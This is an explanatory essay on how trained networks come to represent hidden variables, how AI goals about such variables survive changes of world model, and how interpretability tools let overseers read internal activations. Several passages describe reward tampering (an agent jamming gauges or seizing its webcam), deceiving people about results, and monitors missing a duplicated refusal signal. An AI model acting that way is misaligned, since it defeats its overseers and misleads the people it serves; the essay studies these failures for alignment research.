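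One of their examples is a source that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. If the first two digits observed are "01", the next digit is the random one. If they are "10", the 0 could be either the random digit or the fixed one. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01" and has a 75% chance of being 1 following "10". A predictor's belief states in the two cases therefore differ even though they give the same forecast for the next digit.

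In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states and emitted three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this source the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 internal values to the ideal beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

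A second source produced two random bits, followed by a third that showed whether the first two differed. It had 36 possible belief states, many of which implied the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it didn't need for its next prediction. This information was spread across the layers, and the last layer didn't contain all of it.

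A joint belief about many hidden variables can be very large. For five separate three-state processes, it takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied sources made of several processes and found that transformers formed a separate belief about each process, in nearly perpendicular directions of their internal space.

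All of these sources are much simpler than language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports a more realistic test, which hid an artificial variable in ordinary-looking English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

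A linear map from this network's activity identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that generated the text. The task is hard because each token carries only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. Twenty tokens therefore provide 1 to 2 nats, and distinguishing eight equally likely states takes about 2.1 nats.

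Most of this success didn't depend on learning how the variable moves. A comparison network still scored 52% on the original documents after training on text in which the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven. The two networks were equally accurate before the first switch in each document, when knowing the ring doesn't help.

Jerpelea also tested whether the network represented the eight states themselves in a ring. The network's average activity for each state formed a ring, but this could have been a trace of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. So Jerpelea repeated the test using only the part of each document before the first switch. The ring was then no longer the most prominent pattern, but the true order still fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the comparison network, the true order fitted no better than average.

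### Accurate orbits without Newton's force

A network can also predict very well without forming the variables a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Given the earlier positions of the planets and their sun, it predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

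Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers reasoned that if the network already used something like this force, it should learn to predict it from a few examples. They continued training it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its output. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

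Part of the test may have been unfair to the network. The force on a small planet is proportional to its mass, but its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. It is therefore hard to infer from positions alone how the force differs between planets of different masses at the same distance. This wouldn't excuse errors in the force's direction, which is always towards the sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three features of the design. One was that the original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute a force that depends on distance. The researchers replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, but small errors then accumulated until planets flew off or fell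 into the sun. Adding noise to the training inputs prevented this.

The third feature was the number of past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a linear map could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. This makes sense because two positions show where a planet is heading, but predicting the next one also requires the bend in its path:

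next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For a circular orbit with a radius of 1 in this simulation's units, leaving out the acceleration would cause an error of about 0.04 at each step. A network given only two positions has to calculate the correction for acceleration, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it.

Liu and colleagues say the two-position network found Newton's laws, but every sun in their data had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the terms used earlier, the acceleration was closer to a summary of the observables than to a hidden cause. An ellipse also correctly describes these orbits, and the network that used it made more accurate long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. The researchers speculate that the two-position network would do better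 in situations unlike its training data.

### What a capable agent has to contain

Other researchers have studied what an agent must contain if it succeeds at enough different tasks. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result for an agent that stays in one environment but pursues many goals.

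The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a button jams a machine with probability P. The agent's goal is either to make move A and then press the button 100 times with at most k jams, or to make move B and then press it 100 times with more than k jams. If P is 0.3, a competent agent makes move B when k is small and switches to A when k is near 30. Anyone who varies k and watches for the switch can therefore estimate P from the agent's choices alone. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n steps, then the error of such an estimate is at most

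√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001 steps. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, because it can choose the best action without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains this information, but not that the agent plans with it. It also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, so there are no latent variables. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it observed only part of the state.

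Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such environments. It still holds if the goals refer to the true states, even when every state looks the same to the agent. An agent in that position can do no better than act at random after its first move, but it must make the right first move, and this depends on the hidden probabilities. The extension also covers agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is less than one half. (At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every choice and reveal nothing.)

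The conclusion may not hold if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, every policy does equally well on such goals. The information an agent needs therefore depends on where its training signal comes from. If a trainer weighs the machine's load after each trial and rewards the agent accordingly, the agent needs information about the load to succeed. If the reward depends only on the gauges, it needs only information that helps to predict or control them.

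Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studied agents that bet on what they will observe after a series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same reading, but a gauge has a 90% chance of reading high tomorrow after the first and a 10% chance after the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories has to bet the same way after both, so it wins half of its bets on average when it could have won 90%. An agent that rarely falls this far short must therefore remember the difference. The result requires good performance only on average across tasks.

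The theorem requires only that the agent's memory separate histories with different forecasts. A predictive state representation would do this without representing a hidden load. Even perfect betting may not reveal the forecasts, because an agent bets on "high" whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi shows that one can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between betting on the gauge and entering lotteries with known odds. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish histories that its tasks never test.

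In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories there. If the same action is good enough in both, the agent can treat them as the same environment, even if they work very differently.

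One experiment used a simple maze with a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in half of the trials. An agent without memory reached its goal 19% of the time, which is worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing one direction. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When they first reached the fork, their internal activity contained no information about whether the controls were swapped, because they hadn't yet tried them. On later visits, a simple classifier could detect this from their activity with 97% to 100% accuracy. The remaining failures weren't all due to missing information, since a version of the agent with recurrent memory succeeded only 78% of the time even when it was told which controls it had.

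### When training produces the latent and when it produces a shortcut

The belief-state experiments and the theorems suggest that training produces a variable corresponding to a latent when the latent's value affects outcomes that the training scores. Next-token prediction scores many such outcomes, but it can leave some distinctions out. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they later trained the networks to draw the board, the drawings often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had often recovered only enough of the position to list the next moves.

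The same shortcut appeared in a simpler world, where a marker moves along a line of two to five positions. The researchers trained each network on small new tasks that depended only on the marker's position. They checked whether the network gave the same answers for sequences that ended in the same position and different answers for sequences that ended in different positions. The networks did well with few positions and worse as the number grew. Every move is legal at the middle positions, so a network can't distinguish them by their legal moves. The transformer did worst throughout, possibly because it can look back at the whole sequence of moves, whereas the other networks have to keep a running summary. But the transformer didn't have the same disadvantage in Othello.

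These distinctions do matter for later moves, as they did in the belief-state experiments, where the transformers kept them. The results differ partly because the sources differed and partly because the tests measured different things. A linear map shows that a network contains information about a hidden state. Vafa and colleagues' test shows whether the network uses that information when it learns something new, so a network could pass the first test and fail the second.

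A shortcut is also likely when another variable predicts the training data at least as well as the intended one. The ellipse did so for the orbits, and the network calculated the force instead only because its memory was limited. More data from the same source wouldn't have removed the ellipse's advantage, because the ellipse was correct for every orbit in it. Data in which the shortcut fails, such as orbits disturbed by a passing star, would remove that advantage.

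Even without a shortcut, training usually determines a latent only up to some recoding. For example, the guarantee for joint-embedding models allows rotations, and scrambling made the double pendulum's variables unrecognisable.

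## What happens to an AI system's goals when its unobserved variables change?

A forecaster can recode or replace its unobserved variables freely, but a system whose goal refers to one of them has less freedom.

### Goals about gauges and goals about the load

Suppose an agent has to keep the machine's load light, and the load is currently heavy or light with equal probability. The agent can unload the machine, which subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome, or jam all four needles at low, which subtracts 0.01. The table compares two ways to write the goal. The gauge goal's value is the fraction of gauges that read low. The load goal's value is 1 if the load is light and 0 if heavy.

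| Action | Expected value, gauge goal | Expected value, load goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unload the machine | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Jam the needles | 0.99 | 0.49 |

An agent with the gauge goal jams the needles. It would prefer this even if unloading were just as easy, because working gauges read high 10% of the time under a light load and jammed ones never do.

One advantage of goals about observables is that the list of possible sensor readings stays the same however much the agent's model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers defining goals this way but rejects it, because people build agents to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

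People also have goals about things they will never observe. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of an AI system that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. The person ranks worlds with news photographs of mass graves low, but can't notice killings that no picture shows. The system may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

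As long as an agent's model stays fixed, we can always rewrite a goal about a latent as a goal about observations and actions. The agent assigns each combination of readings and actions a value equal to the probability that the load is light. Four low readings are then worth 0.9998 if the needles are free and 0.5 if they are jammed. An agent that uses these values behaves exactly like one with the load goal, so nobody could tell from behaviour alone which goal it has.

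The two goals diverge when the model improves. Suppose the agent learns that all four needles drop to low whenever their shared power supply fails. The load goal needs no revision, because the agent just recalculates the probability of a light load. The table still gives 0.9998 to four low readings during a power failure, even though they then reveal nothing about the load. A latent in a goal therefore keeps the goal about the same thing while beliefs about the evidence change, which a latent in a forecast doesn't have to do. This works only if the revised model still contains the latent.

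### Diamonds and the discovery of the nucleus

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work, examines what happens to a goal when the AI system's world model changes and no longer contains the unobserved variable that the goal refers to. Its example is an agent with unlimited computing power that has to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

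The first difficulty is finding the atoms in the agent's model. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory inputs. Its designers know what a program's output means, because the output must match the signal from the agent's webcam. They have no general way to find diamonds inside an arbitrary program, so they can reward the agent only for what it sees. If they reward it for pictures of diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show itself those pictures.

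Suppose designers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make diamonds. They allow it only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, each labelled with its element, so that a short program can measure the amount of diamond in any hypothesis. When the agent sees the results of experiments on nuclei, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow it. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

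This agent makes the same choices as an agent that believes in nuclei but doesn't care about diamonds made of them. A universe doesn't affect the comparison between actions if it has zero probability or if every outcome in it has the same value.

The sensible response to the discovery would be to redefine a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons. According to Arbital, no known general formula produces this response. Even here, the new definition decides whether atoms with different numbers of neutrons all count as carbon, which the old one left open. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-13 have seven and those of carbon-14 have eight. If "carbon" means only the common kind, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond no longer count, because about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13 and an atom counts only if its four neighbours are carbon too. No experiment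 can show which definition the goal requires. Arbital compares this with deciding whether to treat chimpanzees as persons. Biologists can describe a chimpanzee's brain in detail, but people still have to decide which of its features matter.

The agent could ask its programmers, but it would also need to identify "programmers" in a world that now seems to contain only quantum fields. A commenter on the entry replies that this difficulty comes from the toy example. The commenter argues that an agent that learned what a programmer is from experience can repeat the learning process after its model of physics changes, and that nobody expects to write a real system's goals directly in terms of atoms. This is a good reason not to fix an ontology in advance, but it doesn't answer the question about isotopes, since the agent had no earlier experience that distinguished them.

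Arbital also predicts that a realistic system will face the problem long before it discovers new physics, because it will first find more efficient ways to represent diamonds. One proposed remedy is to identify a concept by its role, such as "whatever causes pictures of diamonds". This is similar to Ramsey's way of replacing theoretical terms and can be ambiguous in the same way. After the discovery of the power supply, for example, "whatever makes the four gauges vary together" fits both the load and the supply.

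### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one automatically. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

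new value of s = sum over old states t of φ(t | s) × old value of t

To choose φ, the method also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and requires each model to imitate the other as well as possible. Starting from a new state, one can translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method minimises

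sum over actions of [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the right-hand end cell. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of a simple search program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second cell, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The right-hand end therefore has a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope.

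The imitation is far from perfect. Moving right from the middle cell always takes the agent to the fourth cell, but the prediction translated through the old model gives that cell a probability of only 36%. This error does no harm here because the agent plans with the new model and uses the old one only to assign values.

A more serious problem is that de Blanc's method uses only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include the programmer's reason for choosing a goal. Suppose the agent's goal was instead to stand in the second of the four cells, which was next to the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the second cell is still next to the left end, but the third is now the one two steps from the right end. De Blanc's map gives the second cell a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent goes to the second cell whichever description the programmer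 had in mind.

Structure can also leave the translation completely undetermined. If an old model distinguishes a load of medicine from a load of gravel, but the two behave alike and give the same readings, then a map that swaps them scores the same as one that doesn't, and an agent's goal could change from medicine to gravel. The method also has to map every new state to some distribution over old states, so it can't show that a new state has no counterpart in the old model.

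De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped others would improve on it. It takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous quantities or changes in the agent's sensors. Progress since then has been limited. In *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, Zarncke (August 2026) matched research programmes to open problems and found little evidence on whether a goal survives when an agent's world model is rebuilt. Some of the gaps may come from how the work was classified.

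### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal. When an AI system is supposed to help a person, the goal starts in the person's model and the system has a different and perhaps better one. Wentworth describes this situation with an idealised person who has a causal model over variables X and chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here u is the person's utility function, "do" means that the action is an intervention, and the expectation E uses the probabilities in the person's own model. Most of the variables that u depends on are latents, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person wants these latents to actually have good values, so a high estimate of u isn't enough.

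The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to those latents. Wentworth gives several reasons this is hard. The latents may correspond to nothing in the system's model. The person's data may not determine the latents' values. The person may never have estimated those values, because people work out only the parts of their model that a decision requires. For example, someone can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger, since few of their choices predictably affect the stranger.

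Asking the person to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the problem. The person would have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval person's. An owner of the machine who knows nothing about the power supply might approve a plan to switch it off, because they would see four low needles and conclude that the load was light. The system therefore can't rely on the person's model for its predictions. But if it uses only its own model, that model may lack the variables that the utility function needs.

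Vanessa Kosoy suggested a solution in a review of the post. The designers fix an "ontological model" that contains the latents the goal refers to but leaves much of their behaviour unspecified. Every hypothesis the agent considers must include a map from its own states to that model. One hypothesis about the machine might add a power supply and another might divide the load into crates, but each needs a map that specifies which of its states count as "heavy". The goal is then defined under every hypothesis, so the agent can learn without an ontological crisis. The drawback is that the ontological model never changes. If the gauges respond to a thousand small disturbances and no single load, the agent can't consider a hypothesis that describes this unless some of the hypothesis's states are labelled "heavy".

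### Goals about things that don't exist

Wentworth uses ghosts as an example of a latent variable that matches nothing in the world. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy doesn't just want to believe they are happy, but there may be nothing in the world that an AI system could change to make them happy.

Even if there are no ghosts to please, ceasing to believe in them may not be harmless, because other values can depend on that belief. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) changes the example to a society where almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains the importance of honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. Somebody who stopped believing in ghosts could keep all these values and drop only the explanation. They could also drop every value that depended on the ghosts and keep the rest, such as physical pleasure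 and dancing, or try to work out which values they would have had anyway.

A system that modelled these people well could predict which of these things they would do. But they might not trust their first reaction, and might want time and help to think about it. In that case, the system could accurately predict what they would conclude and still not know what it should do for them.

Many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one hidden condition. An AI system might model the symptoms and their links in detail without a variable for depression. If its goal were to cure depression, it could fall back on people's cruder model, which would make its treatments worse, or it could aim to convince people that depression had been cured, which would be a disaster.

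Demski attributes the difficulty to the difference between using a latent variable in calculations and believing it is real. People can introduce a latent variable for convenience, then start to treat it as a further fact about the world and want a system to change it.

### Does naming the concept solve the problem?

AI systems that learn from human language seem to acquire human concepts from it. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that people can therefore find the right variable in an advanced system's model by describing the concept in English. Motivation would remain a separate problem, since an alien could understand human happiness perfectly after a long conversation and still not care about it. Another commenter later pointed out that language models can already identify which butter someone means by "pass the butter", and considered the problem of telling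 a machine what we mean largely solved.

Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the system, the people training the system have to know which variable it is or have some other way to direct the training at it. Suppose someone trains a system to maximise how often they press a button, and promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what they mean, but it can still give them a design with dangerous side effects that they won't notice until after they press the button. Wentworth argued that the alien raises the same issue, because any method of making it care about happiness, from labelled examples to brain surgery, has to pick out happiness and not something similar.

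Part of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means. A system might connect the word "load" to the same thing in the world as its users do, or it might only predict very accurately how they will react to sentences about loads. Ordinary conversation rarely shows which of these a system is doing, because people's reactions are usually right about everyday things like butter. Training with human feedback can reward either one, so research on eliciting latent knowledge looks for ways to get the first.

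Language models have weakened one form of the worry, that an advanced system would have no counterpart to everyday human concepts, but they haven't eliminated it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting AI systems to have ontologies that are fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth is more hopeful because natural latents might give people and machines the same concepts. But even perfectly shared concepts wouldn't solve the problem in the fusion example, since the system there already understands the request.

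### Whose standard decides what counts as a good translation?

Wentworth treats the problem as translation between models. He expects that a general method for matching latents is possible, provided it reports an error when a latent has no good match, as with ghosts. Demski doubts that researchers should impose any such method from outside, because how to carry a concept into a new model depends partly on what the person wants.

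People can believe that someone else tracks a hidden variable better than they do. For example, most of us would trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed somebody is, even if we couldn't follow the theory. Demski proposes that an AI system's estimate of a hidden variable should likewise be reliably correlated with the variable's true value, according to the beliefs of the person it is helping. If the estimate only had to correlate with the person's own estimate, the system could achieve this by deceiving them.

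The same reasoning applies to the system's beliefs. If a system became convinced that the Moon was made of blue cheese, it could pursue the right goals with plans that nobody else had reason to trust. Demski therefore wants the system to start from people's values and from the prior beliefs they would endorse on reflection. If people have good reason to trust the system's methods, those beliefs already support its conclusions, so starting from them loses nothing.

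This standard gives a sensible answer to the question about isotopes, which structure alone couldn't settle. It also allows for failure, since people may believe that no variable in the system's model tracks what they care about. Its weakness is that people can be wrong about what tracks the truth. The owner who doesn't know about the power supply thinks the gauges track the load, and would approve a system that relied on them.

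### Adding, splitting and dropping a latent

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems that differ in difficulty. In some, the new model describes the old concept in more detail. In others, several different things can realise the old concept, or the two models have no common measure. An agent that changes its unobserved variables should treat these cases differently.

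A goal can justify adding an unobserved variable that doesn't improve any prediction, such as whether a load is medicine or gravel. A network trained on gauge readings won't learn that distinction. An agent whose owner wants medicine therefore has a reason to look for a new sensor, since it can't determine from its present data which load it has.

Splitting a latent is harmless for forecasts but can be risky for goals. While the agent can't tell two kinds of carbon apart, it uses them in the proportions found in nature. Once it can, it may use only the kind that is easier to make into diamond. Suppose the diamond maximiser can make 10 tonnes of diamond from ordinary carbon or 20 tonnes from carbon-14, and thinks there is a 50% chance that its programmers would count carbon-14 diamond as diamond. Either choice has an expected value of 10 tonnes. If the agent asks first, it makes 20 tonnes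 if the answer is yes and 10 if it is no, an average of 15. Asking is therefore worth up to 5 tonnes of diamond, which supports Arbital's advice to ask about such ambiguities instead of averaging over them.

Dropping a latent calls for the most care. A forecaster can delete one as soon as it no longer improves predictions enough to justify its parameters, but an agent with a goal about that latent should first find out whether the new model has explained it or refuted it. The motion of molecules explains temperature, so a thermostat's goal still makes sense. The agent can delete "temperature" from its calculations, but it should keep the old definition so that it can still work out the temperature from the molecules.

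If an unobserved variable in the agent's goal turns out to match nothing real, the agent has to go back to the reason for the goal. Suppose the owner wanted a light load to protect the machine's bearings, but the gauges respond to many small disturbances rather than to a single load. The agent can then try to reduce the disturbances that wear out the bearings, whether or not they move the gauges. It can do this only if someone recorded the owner's reason or can still explain it.

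## Can overseers tell what an AI system's internal variable stands for?

An overseer who wants to know whether a system aims for a light load or merely for low needle readings first has to find the variable that represents the load in the system's model. If an engineer wrote the model by hand, it has a node labelled "load". A trained network has only activations, the thousands of unlabelled numbers it computes at each layer from an input. Interpretability researchers have three main ways to work out what activations stand for.

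### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To look for the load in the activations, researchers would weigh it on many occasions, record the activations each time, and fit a linear function that predicts the measured weight from the activations. The linear map that recovered belief states from transformers was a probe of this kind. If a probe predicts well on new data, the activations contain information about the property.

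Probes need labelled examples, so they find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero for any given input:

features = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

The function σ keeps the features nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and x, plus a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers or a language model then read the texts that activate a feature and describe what those texts have in common. Researchers score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active in other texts.

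The third method is to change the activations and watch what the network does. Researchers can switch a component off (ablation), give it the value it had on another input (patching), or add a fixed direction to a layer's activations (steering). If the output changes, the component affects it. Radford and colleagues used this method to show that their sentiment neuron influenced the text their network generated.

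### Three levels of evidence

In the position paper that treats latents as coordinates, Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into Judea Pearl's three causal levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Their worked example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

At the level of association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused and check whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, an overseer can conclude that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that it causes refusal. An earlier layer might detect a topic such as weapons, and that detection might affect both the activations and the decision to refuse.

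To test by intervention, researchers replace the activations and compare refusal rates. If a replacement raises refusals from 20% to 60% of the test prompts, an overseer can conclude that it affects refusal on similar prompts. The result doesn't show that researchers have found the only mechanism, or that the replacement will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

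A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether the replacement would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it complied with. Average compliance rates don't settle this. The model originally complied with 80% of the prompts, and the replacement may have turned anywhere from half to three-quarters of those into refusals, depending on how many of the original refusals it undid. An overseer can rerun the network on the same prompt with the replacement and see whether it refuses. But the answer holds only for that prompt, and it depends on what stays fixed when the activations change. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

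The table applies these distinctions to some common findings.

| Finding | What an overseer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the load | The activations contain information about the load | Whether the network uses it |
| A description predicts when an SAE feature is active | The feature tends to occur in the contexts described | Whether the feature plays that role in the network, and whether other features would do as well |
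| Patching a component changes the behaviour | The component affects the behaviour on the inputs tested | Whether the behaviour depends on that component |
| Steering along a direction makes the model more honest | The direction gives some control over honesty | Whether the network itself uses that direction to represent honesty |

The gap in the third row matters for monitoring. For example, a network might have two copies of a refusal signal and refuse if either is on. Patching the first copy on causes refusals, so it looks like the mechanism. But switching it off has no effect while the second copy is on, and an overseer who monitors only the first copy will miss refusals that happen when only the second is on.

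Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In about half, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports, for instance when a paper calls a set of components "the circuit" after a patching experiment. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

### Features that depend on the tool

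If SAEs recovered a network's own concepts, SAEs of different sizes should recover the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they contained information the smaller SAE had missed. Others repeated information the smaller SAE already had but divided it among features differently.

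A larger SAE doesn't necessarily divide concepts into more basic parts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square takes two active features. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square takes only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours the nine combinations, although they add no information. An overseer looking for "blue" in the nine-feature SAE would find three features that each cover only some of the blue objects. In an SAE trained on GPT-2, they found a feature for "Einstein". A second SAE, trained on the first one's features, split it into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

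Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction. On a small language model, Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

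Many of the unshared features make sense, such as one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An overseer who searches an SAE for a worrying concept and doesn't find it therefore can't conclude that the network lacks the concept. SAEs were more consistent with each other when they used an older activation function, were smaller, or trained for longer.

The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. In artificial data, groups of unstable features covered the same small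 region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. This resembles the machine with two latents, where the readings determined the plane containing load and temperature but not which directions in that plane represented them.

A good description doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful either. Joshi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which descriptions scored high even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. One likely reason is that a random network still responds differently to different words, so a feature that is active on one word gets an accurate description. An overseer should therefore compare a description's score with the scores from a random network of the same design.

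### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Researchers often want to know both which algorithm a network follows and what its parts stand for. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards lead to a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. The two algorithms have different intermediate variables.

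The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each gave perfect answers on their own. They then listed the ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps consistent with their activity, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and used interventions to look for each in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 different placements that passed every test.

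Many of these explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons. That matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but less to someone who only wants to know which algorithm it uses. But the algorithm itself is still ambiguous, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't resolve this. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though not to one.

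Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so these counts don't directly apply to one. Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network than the earlier ones, which told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

### When the map does the work

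The interventions in the second search are the standard test for causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. The test needs a map from each variable to the corresponding aspects of the activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace the aspects that stand for one variable in the first run with those from the second, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. This is more demanding than a probe because the activations have to affect the network's output in the same way that the variable affects the algorithm's.

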